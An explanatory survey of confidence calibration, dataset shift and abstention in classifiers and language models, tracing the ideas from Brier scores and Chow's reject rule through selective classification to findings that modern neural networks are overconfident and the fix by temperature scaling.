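# Calibration under distribution shift and the origins of research on language-model self-knowledge

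## Confidence, calibration and dataset shift: the basic ideas

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecasts come true. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to machine-learning models that attach probabilities to their predictions, such as labels for photographs or answers to trivia questions. These probabilities can affect decisions. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that a doctor would probably handle a patient whose eye scan indicated a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one whose scan indicated 30%, even though a classifier would call neither scan diseased.

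Dataset shift, or distribution shift, is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco that then has to drive through a Boston winter, with snow it has never encountered. The car will probably drive worse, and its confidence may not drop to match.

Research on the self-knowledge of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, studies whether a model produces any signal that separates the questions it will get right from the ones it will get wrong. Most of the terms are easiest to learn with a classifier, a simpler system that picks one label from a fixed list.

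### From raw scores to confidence

A classifier for handwritten digits takes an image and computes ten raw scores, called logits, one for each digit. A logit can be any number, and the ten do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the score of label k. Suppose there are three labels, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier predicts the first label. Its confidence, in the usual sense, is the highest of the probabilities, here 67%.

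Exponentials grow fast, so small changes in the scores produce large changes in confidence. Raising the first score from 2 to 4, for example, increases the confidence from 67% to 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many of classifiers' high-confidence errors to this effect. When they fed random noise to a digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%.

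No step in the calculation checks the 67% against real outcomes. Training penalises a network for putting little probability on the correct label, which discourages confident mistakes to some extent, but Rudner and Toner stress that this does not necessarily produce calibrated scores. A prediction scored at 99.9% may be no more likely to be right than one scored at 95%.

### Next tokens, sampling and temperature

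A language model ends in the same softmax, but its labels are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There are typically 50,000 to 200,000 of them (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given the words "The study found that", a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men", 3% on "students", and the rest on thousands of other tokens. It picks one, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next position, until it produces a special token that means "stop". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an answer with a probability of 0.36.

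Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time, and that text tends to be dull and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "participants" would come up about eight times in a hundred. A model that samples can give different answers to the same question, and researchers can measure the spread of those answers.

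Temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every logit by the temperature, T, before the softmax. With the scores 2, 1 and 0 from above, a temperature of 2 flattens the probabilities to 51%, 31% and 19%, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to 87%, 12% and 2%. The order of the probabilities never changes, so the predicted label stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes two uses for this operation. Engineers who want a better calibrated classifier fit T to a new set of labelled examples. People who use language models mostly set it by hand, to get more or less varied text. Barolo notes that GPT-5 has a setting for reasoning effort instead of temperature, so its users can no longer do this and outside researchers have lost a research tool.

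Raising the temperature of a single softmax always makes its distribution more spread out. This can fail for text, because the program applies the temperature to one token at a time. Mattei and Loureiro construct a tiny language model that writes two tokens. The first is a nearly even choice, 51 to 49. The more likely option leads to another nearly even choice, and the less likely one leads to a second token that is 99% settled. Lowering the temperature favours the more likely first token, which makes the second token harder to predict. Over part of the range, the two-token text as a whole becomes less predictable as the temperature falls. The effect in this example is small, and whether it matters in real language models is an open question, but it shows that a notion that behaves well for one label can behave oddly for a sequence of labels.

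### Base models and post-trained models

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with another quiz question. To get an answer, researchers usually put a few example questions with answers before the real question.

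Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. Reinforcement learning then rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The reward may come from human preferences, often through a second network trained to predict them, or from a program that checks whether the mathematics is right or the code runs.

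Pre-training and post-training affect confidence differently because they reward different things. Pre-training scores a model on the probability it gave to the token that came next, so over many texts the model does best by giving each continuation its true probability. Rewarding a preferred answer provides no such incentive. It makes that answer more likely, and Barolo notes that post-training reshapes the model's probabilities in this way. A base model and its post-trained version can therefore give the same answer to a question with different confidence.

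### Calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain calibration with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8: one expects 80 of them to be correct. In general, a model is perfectly calibrated if

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right.

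Model A reports 60% confidence in each of its ten answers, and six are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. But because its confidence scores are all the same, they don't help distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones.

Model B assigns 99% confidence to each of its six right answers and 90% to each of its four wrong ones. Its ranking is perfect, because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Its calibration is very poor, because its average confidence is about 95% but only 60% of its answers are right, and none of the answers it gave at 90% was correct.

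The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 such pairs. Model B orders all 24 correctly and scores 1.0. Model A gives both answers in every pair the same confidence, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy.

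Which model is more useful depends on the job. Someone who accepted only answers with confidence above 95% would get six correct answers and no errors from Model B, while any cutoff applied to Model A accepts either all ten answers or none. But a planner who needs to know how many mistakes to expect should prefer Model A, because its confidence correctly implies four in ten, while Model B's implies about one in twenty. Model B is easier to repair. With enough labelled examples, an engineer could learn to treat its 99% as "right" and its 90% as "wrong". This method can't separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence.

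Real systems are often closer to Model B than one might guess. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier averaged 86% confidence on the images it got wrong, yet its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97. Language models are worse at this separation on factual questions. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) collected published results and found that AUROC mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. A value of 0.79, which the paper cites as one study's average, would correspond to ordering 19 of the 24 pairs correctly. That is well above chance, but reaching a low error rate can still require withholding many correct answers. In the paper's simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%.

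Researchers disagree about which property the field has neglected. Yona and colleagues think that work on language models has celebrated good calibration and paid too little attention to ranking. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues instead that studies which compare the meanings of a model's answers report AUROC and ignore calibration. Both can be right because they discuss different bodies of work. A practical reason to report only ranking is that calibration makes sense only for numbers on a probability scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because the confidence that language models state in words or figures is often on the wrong scale.

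### Two kinds of shift

Model A's 60% confidence was calibrated for those ten questions. If it gets only three of ten harder questions right, the same 60% is badly overconfident, even though the model has not changed. Calibration depends on both the model and the data, so dataset shift can destroy it.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, divide shift into two cases. In one, the inputs change but the correct label is still among the model's options, as when a 3 is rotated or a photograph of a dog is blurred. Their photograph tests used 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. Accuracy normally falls as the distortion gets worse, and ideally confidence falls with it, so that a model that is right 50% of the time on heavily blurred images also has about 50% confidence in its answers. Because every image still has a correct label, researchers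 can measure accuracy and calibration in the ordinary way.

In the other case, the input belongs to none of the classes the network has learned. Ovadia and colleagues showed letters to a network trained only on digits, and pictures of house numbers to one trained to recognise animals and vehicles. No label is correct for such inputs, so accuracy and calibration are undefined. Researchers can still check whether the network is less confident on them than on familiar inputs.

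Softmax probabilities must sum to one over a fixed set of labels, so a classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of the above". Rudner and Toner imagine a zip-code reader that encounters a bug squashed on the page and must still divide its probability among ten digits. They argue that adding an eleventh label does not solve the problem, because nobody has a sample of everything that could turn up.

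Softmax confidence can be useful for ranking inputs even when it is worthless as a probability. An average confidence of 91% on random noise is far too high, but the confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so Hendrycks and Gimpel could use it to tell digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) puts the results of such tests between 75% and 99%, depending on the dataset and the network, and describes this as surprising because nothing in the softmax was designed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

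### Uncertainty in the question and uncertainty in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the example of whether a fair coin will land heads, where the best possible answer is 50% and no further training will improve on it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data can remove it. For example, a model might split its probability between two answers when asked which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*, a question of the type that Yona and colleagues use to probe rare facts. The question has one definite answer, but the model lacks the information to give it. A softmax may put 50% on the leading answer in both cases, so that number alone is not enough to tell which kind of uncertainty is present.

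The distinction is clear in these examples but much less so in general. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show in *Position* that its established definitions contradict one another. Suppose a learner has narrowed the explanations of a coin's behaviour to two, that it always lands heads or that it always lands tails. If epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement among the remaining explanations, it is at its maximum, because the two predict opposite outcomes. If it depends on how many explanations remain, it is close to zero, because only two are left. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice, since estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 in experiments that Kirchhof and colleagues review.

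The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is even less clear in conversation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. Given the question alone, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because no amount of film knowledge reveals which country the person means. But the chatbot can remove the uncertainty by asking, and uncertainty that can be removed this way is supposed to be epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues still see some value in the two terms as rough labels, provided that whoever uses them explains what they mean, and that seems fair.

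### When the output is free text

Each of a digit classifier's ten possible outputs means something different, but a language model can give the same answer in many ways. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. Its most probable sentence has a probability of only 40%, even though the three sentences together give Paris a probability of 100%. This variation in wording looks like uncertainty, and *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) observes that it can occur when the model knows the answer perfectly well.

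The difficulty hardly arises on multiple-choice questions, because the whole answer is a single token (A, B, C or D) and the classifier's definitions apply unchanged. For longer answers, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, distinguish calibration of the next token from calibration of the meaning. To measure confidence in a meaning, they sample many answers, group those that mean the same, and take the share in the largest group. The groups work somewhat like a classifier's labels, but another language model must first reduce each answer to a short standard form, so the confidence also depends on how well that model does this.

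Shift is also harder to define for a language model. Free text has no fixed list of labels for an input to fall outside, and a language model, unlike the zip-code reader, can write "I don't know". Its training data cover so much of the web that it is often unclear whether a given question is unfamiliar to it. Each of these ideas was defined for a system that chooses from a list, and it is not obvious which of them still have a clear meaning when the system writes free text.

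## 1950–2017: Scoring forecasts and declining to answer

Two basic tools for working with confidence came from practical problems of the 1950s. Weather services needed a fair way to grade forecasts, and makers of machines that read business documents had to decide when a machine should leave a character unread.

### The Brier score

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters to "hedge", that is, to issue the forecast that would score well instead of the one they believed. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score for forecasts stated as probabilities. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, the version in common use today is

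Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability of rain on occasion i, and xᵢ is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Brier's own formula also counts the error on "no rain", which doubles every value. On that doubled scale, ten forecasts in the paper score 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill could have done no better than to say 30% every time, which would have scored 0.42.

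Hedging does not pay under this score, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q but announces p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The announcement does not affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a score of 0.21 for announcing 70% and 0.30 for announcing certain rain. If the score were the plain difference between p and x, without the square, the expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, so exaggerating would give the better score. Statisticians call a score proper if nobody can improve their expected result by announcing something other than their true belief. Developers pre-train language models with another proper score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

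### What the score adds together

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that nₖ forecasts gave the probability pₖ and the event followed a fraction oₖ of them. Let ō be how often the event happened overall. Then

Brier score = ō(1 − ō) − (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)².

The first part, uncertainty, is large when the event happens about half the time. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecasts sort occasions into groups with different outcomes, and higher resolution lowers the score. The third is misleadingly called reliability, though it measures miscalibration, so zero is best. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this decomposition to proper scores in general.

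The two models from the previous section each got six of ten answers right. Model A gave 60% confidence to every answer, and Model B gave 99% to its right answers and 90% to its wrong ones. If the event is "the answer is correct", their scores split as follows.

| | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

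Model A has the better score, but relabelling Model B's two confidence levels as 100% and 0% would bring its score down to zero.

Two weather forecasters who cover the same days have the same uncertainty term in their Brier scores, because the term depends only on how often it rained. When the event being forecast is whether a model's answer is correct, the term depends on the model's own accuracy. It is 0.24 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. One language model can therefore have a lower Brier score than another just because it gets more answers right.

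Brier had already noticed both properties in real forecasts. In a series of 85 forecasts, rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but it rained only half the time when forecasters gave a chance of 80% or more. Brier advised them to adjust their scale. He added that forecasts whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies are useful only if the forecaster also gives probabilities near 0 or 1 often enough. Some of his colleagues at the Weather Bureau disliked the score at first, which he attributed partly to their disappointment at how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

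### Chow's rule

In the 1950s C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. The machine turned each character into an electrical signal and compared it with the signals of all possible characters. Poor printing and electrical noise made some signals ambiguous. Chow's 1957 paper, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, added a "rejection channel" that let the machine decline to name a character and leave it for a second scan or a human. Agrawala (1977) reprinted the paper and Chow's 1970 sequel, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

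Chow attached a cost to each outcome. A misreading costs more than a rejection, which costs more than a correct reading. The costs can differ between mistakes, since reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9. In the simplest case a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the machine's best guess has probability p of being right, then guessing has an expected cost of 1 − p, and abstaining always costs c. Guessing is cheaper when 1 − p is less than c, so the rule is:

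answer only if confidence exceeds 1 − c.

If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of c = 0.2, the confidence threshold is 0.8. Naming a character with 90% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.1, so the machine should name it. At 60% confidence the expected penalty is 0.4, so the machine should abstain. Guessing on a hundred such characters would produce about 40 errors and a total penalty of about 40, while rejecting them all would give a penalty of 20. Later proposals to penalise language models for wrong answers on benchmarks are based on the same calculation.

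The 1970 paper showed that the error rate among accepted characters cannot exceed c, because each accepted character has at most a probability c of being wrong. It also showed that each further reduction in errors requires rejecting more characters than the last. A character at a threshold of 0.8 has a one in five chance of being misread, so the machine has to reject about five such characters to avoid one error. At a threshold of 0.99, it has to reject about a hundred.

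Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without checking a single answer. The calculation relies on the machine's confidence. If it accepts 1,000 characters with an average confidence of 98%, about 20 of them should be wrong. This was useful because the machine could count its own rejections, but a person had to inspect the documents to find errors.

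All of this assumes that the probabilities are correct, and Chow admitted that realistic estimates of the noise were hard to obtain. If a machine is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and abstaining carries a loss of 0.2, then under Chow's rule it will answer at an expected loss of 0.3. The label-free estimate of the error rate would also be wrong, and the machine's output alone would not reveal this. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

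### The risk–coverage curve

Costs are often hard to state. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where it is unclear what cost to assign to a needless handover or a missed one. The alternative is to fix an acceptable error rate and answer as many questions as possible without exceeding it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, in contrast to Chow's cost-based model.

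El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, made this trade-off the centre of a theory. They cite Chow's two papers as among the earliest studies of the problem, which they renamed selective classification. A selective classifier has two parts, a classifier f that produces an answer and a selection function g that is 1 if the system gives the answer and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those:

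coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[error(x) · g(x)] / coverage.

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk, and plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and its wrong answers rank fifth, eighth and tenth in confidence. Answering everything gives 100% coverage and 30% risk. Answering the top seven gives 70% coverage and 14% risk, and answering the top four gives 40% coverage with no errors. Risk does not always fall as coverage falls, since answering the top five gives 20% risk, which is higher than for the top seven.

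This curve depends only on how the confidence scores rank the answers. Halving every score would leave the curve unchanged but make a calibrated model underconfident. Chow's rule needs correct probabilities, whereas selective classification needs only a good ranking and a way to set the threshold.

El-Yaniv and Wiener mainly studied how good the curve could be. They assumed a noise-free setting, where one of the candidate classifiers labels every input correctly. A learner can then keep every candidate that fits the training examples and answer only where all of them agree. It never makes a mistake, because the correct candidate is always among those it kept. If the number of candidates is finite, the share of inputs it refuses shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. If the number is infinite, it must sometimes refuse everything. *Agnostic Selective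 Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) dropped the noise-free assumption and showed that a learner free to abstain on some inputs can match the best available classifier, but the strategy required too much computation to carry out exactly, so they approximated it.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

By 2017 deep networks were the standard way to classify images, and El-Yaniv returned to the subject with Yonatan Geifman. Their paper describes "the ability to know what you don't know" as a rudimentary kind of self-awareness. It takes a network that somebody has already trained and looks for a confidence threshold that satisfies

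Pr(selective risk > r*) < δ

where r* is the error rate that the user will tolerate and δ is a small probability of failure that the user also chooses. The probability refers to the labelled examples used to set the threshold: with bad luck they may be unusually easy, and δ limits the chance that this leads to a threshold that is too low.

The method starts with labelled examples that the network did not train on, ranked by confidence. It tries a threshold in the middle, counts the errors above it, and uses the exact binomial formula to calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count. If 100 accepted answers contain no errors, the true error rate b could still be as high as 6.7%, the value at which (1 − b)¹⁰⁰ falls to 0.001. With 1,000 accepted answers and no errors, the bound is 0.7%. If the bound is below r*, the method tries a lower threshold, and otherwise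 a higher one. For 25,000 examples this takes 15 rounds, and each round uses a fifteenth of δ so that the total chance of failure is at most δ.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001 and tested the thresholds on images they had kept aside. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection.

| Test | Target error | Share answered | Error on those answered |
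|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 79% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 21% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet, first guess | 2% | 26% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, any of five guesses | 2% | 59% | 1.9% |

"Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks" (2017) used the highest softmax probability as its confidence score. It also tested running the network repeatedly with some units switched off at random and measuring how much the output varied. This did about as well on the CIFAR datasets but much worse on ImageNet, where top-1 error at 60% coverage was more than 20%, against 10% for softmax. The guaranteed bound on the error rate would hold with either score, because a poor ranking of inputs by confidence reduces coverage without invalidating the bound.

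The guarantee depends on the labelled examples and the later inputs coming from the same distribution. If an engineer sets the threshold on sharp photographs and the camera then fogs up, the network may still exceed the threshold on many images, but the 2% limit no longer applies to them. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate over all the answers given, so the rate could be well above 2% on one kind of image and lower on the rest. Later methods make a similar assumption about the distribution. *Learn then Test* (2021) places the same binomial bound in a more general framework, and conformal prediction, a related technique that researchers later used to make language models abstain, usually relies on this assumption too.

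The possible applications Geifman and El-Yaniv mention include robotic sales representatives, which could do serious harm by trying to answer questions they did not fully understand.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described five research problems concerning accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed AI systems. The last, in Section 7, was distributional change, the case that the guarantee does not cover. Some of the researchers had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. The paper also gave the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that had never encountered a pet and tried to wash one with soap.

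"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" assumes that a model trains on one distribution, p₀, and runs on another, p\*, with plenty of labelled data from the first and little or none from the second. The model should often perform well on p\*, and it should know when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method cannot tell the model when it is performing badly on p\*, because the method needs labelled examples from the distribution on which the model will run.

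Amodei and colleagues considered a remedy that assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Developers can then give each training example the weight p\*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ is the training distribution and p\* is the distribution in use. If noisy recordings make up 10% of the training data and 50% of the data in use, each of them counts five times. The estimates become useless when the two distributions are far apart, because a few examples get very large weights. Developers also can't test the assumption without labels from the new distribution, so a model that relies on it could fail silently.

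A second remedy is to choose a family of models broad enough to include the true one, so that the same model is best under both distributions. Real models seldom meet that condition, though very large neural networks might come closer. The paper also suggests borrowing methods from economists that assume less. A related idea is to estimate only the model's error rate on the new, unlabelled data. This can work even when the model cannot answer correctly, because the estimate then only has to be high. Chow's calculation also needed no labels, but it assumed the model's probabilities were correct. The methods in the paper instead make assumptions about the errors, for example that different predictors err independently.

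Developers can also train a model on many distributions at once, which one of the paper's authors had found to help with speech. The paper still recommends testing the model on data very different from all of those distributions and detecting inputs that are too unfamiliar.

A system that detects a shift must still decide what to do next. Asking a person may take too long, and if the output is complicated it may be unclear what to ask. A system that can act could also, for example, move closer to a speaker it cannot hear or try a risky chemical reaction in a controlled setting first. The authors knew of little work on this.

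The paper has only loose ties to the earlier literature on abstention. It cites work on conformal prediction, on calibration for complex outputs, and on "knows what it knows" learning, a framework for learners that recognise their own ignorance, but it does not cite Brier, Chow, or El-Yaniv and Wiener. Its proposed experiment is nevertheless a calibration test. Researchers would train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that its confidence stays accurate on noisy and accented speech, even where its transcriptions are poor, without making it worse on the original data.

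## 2015–2019: Neural networks are found to be overconfident

Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold only requires that a network's confidence scores rank its predictions well by how likely they are to be correct. It works even if 90% confidence doesn't correspond to a 90% chance of being correct. In the same years, other researchers studied whether confidence scores could be read as probabilities.

### Expected calibration error

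Meteorologists check calibration with a reliability diagram, which groups forecasts by stated probability and plots how often the event happened in each group. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Diagrams are awkward for comparing dozens of models. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht reduced the diagram to a single number in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014). They repeated the definition in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), which became the usual reference for it.

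They had yes-or-no classifiers in mind, such as a program that predicts whether a patient has a disease. They sorted the predicted probabilities of "yes" into ten bins and calculated the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σᵢ P(i) · |oᵢ − eᵢ|

where P(i) is the share of all predictions that fall in bin i, eᵢ is their average probability, and oᵢ is the fraction of them for which the answer really was yes. This resembles the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, but it uses the absolute size of each gap instead of its square. A companion measure, maximum calibration error, is the largest gap in any bin.

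The same sum works for confidence in an answer. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 right, which is 75%, so the gap is 0.15. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%, so there is no gap. Then

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Confidence differs from accuracy by nine percentage points on average. ECE measures the size of this gap but not its direction, so an underconfident model can have the same ECE as an overconfident one.

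Like Model B, a trained classifier can rank examples perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. On one simulated dataset in the 2015 paper, a classifier had 99% accuracy and an AUROC of 1.00 but an ECE of 0.14.

### The maximum-softmax baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel used confidence to rank predictions. They recorded the highest softmax probability that ordinary trained networks gave for each test input and measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. This method, now called the maximum-softmax baseline, requires no change to the network.

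| Task | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 74% | 0.82 |
| Newsgroup posts, by topic | 7.3% | 53% | 0.89 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 71% | 0.96 |

When errors are rare, AUROC can make a detector look better than it is. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong. For the digits, precision averaged 48% over the possible cut-offs. Random flagging would achieve only 1.7%, but about half of the flagged digits had been classified correctly.

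They used the same score to detect inputs from a different source than the training data. It separated photographs of scenes from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.95, but it did less well on text. For a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics, the AUROC for detecting posts on five other topics was 0.75. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, it was 0.80 on tweets and only 0.61 on blog posts, which are closer in style to a newspaper.

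A speech experiment by Hendrycks and Gimpel showed a limit of using the highest softmax probability to detect unusual inputs. Background noise raised the network's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. Because the network could still do its task, its confidence gave little sign that the recordings had changed, and detected the noisy ones with an average AUROC of only 0.80. They then trained an extra component on recordings with added artificial noise, which raised the average to 0.97 even though the test noises were of different kinds.

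According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and their baseline was still hard to beat five years later. They cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and wrote that estimating when a model is wrong is of great concern to AI safety.

### Newer networks, worse calibration

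In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues at Cornell University reported "with great surprise" that this was no longer true.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017) adapted expected calibration error (ECE) to classifiers with many labels. For each image, it kept only the highest probability and recorded whether the predicted label was right. It then sorted these confidences into 15 bins of equal width and compared average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Most later papers use ECE in this form.

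Guo and colleagues mainly compared LeNet, a five-layer network design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016. They trained both to classify the CIFAR-100 photographs. LeNet was wrong on 45% of the test images, but its average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet made far fewer errors, but its confidence was much too high. They repeated the measurement on six image datasets and four collections of documents, and most ECEs were between 4% and 10%. The last column below gives the ECE after temperature scaling, the correction they recommended.

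| Dataset | Network | Error rate | ECE | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| House numbers | ResNet, 152 layers | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Newsgroup posts | Averaging network, 3 layers | 20.1% | 8.0% | 4.1% |

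The low ECE on house numbers is weak evidence of good calibration, because a network that is right 98% of the time can be overconfident by at most two points on average.

Guo and colleagues then varied four features of the networks, one at a time:

- **Depth.** ECE grew substantially as they added layers to a ResNet.
- **Width.** ECE also grew when they kept 14 layers and put more filters in each.
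- **Batch normalization.** This technique keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range during training. Adding it to a six-layer network improved accuracy slightly and worsened calibration.
- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights, which developers had been reducing because accuracy did not seem to need it. With less of it calibration got worse, and calibration went on improving at penalties beyond the one that gave the best accuracy.

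"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017) could not claim causality, but it offered a mechanism for the overconfidence. Training minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. Moving from 90% to 99% on a correct answer cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The network still makes mistakes on new images, and the extra confidence increases the loss on those. If the probability of the correct label falls from 10% to 1%, the loss rises from 2.3 to 4.6. In one training run, the log loss on test images got worse late in training because the network was overfitting its probabilities, even though the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

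The finding that modern networks are overconfident did not hold for every later design, so it is best read as a result about networks from around 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the newest image models were well calibrated and that highly accurate networks were not generally worse calibrated than older ones. The best calibrated included Vision Transformers, which do not use the sliding filters (convolutions) found in ResNets. Model size and amount of training did not fully explain the differences, which suggests that architecture also mattered.

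### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling uses the temperature T described earlier to correct a classifier's confidence. Guo and colleagues left the network unchanged and fitted T on labelled examples it had not trained on, choosing the value that gave the lowest log loss.

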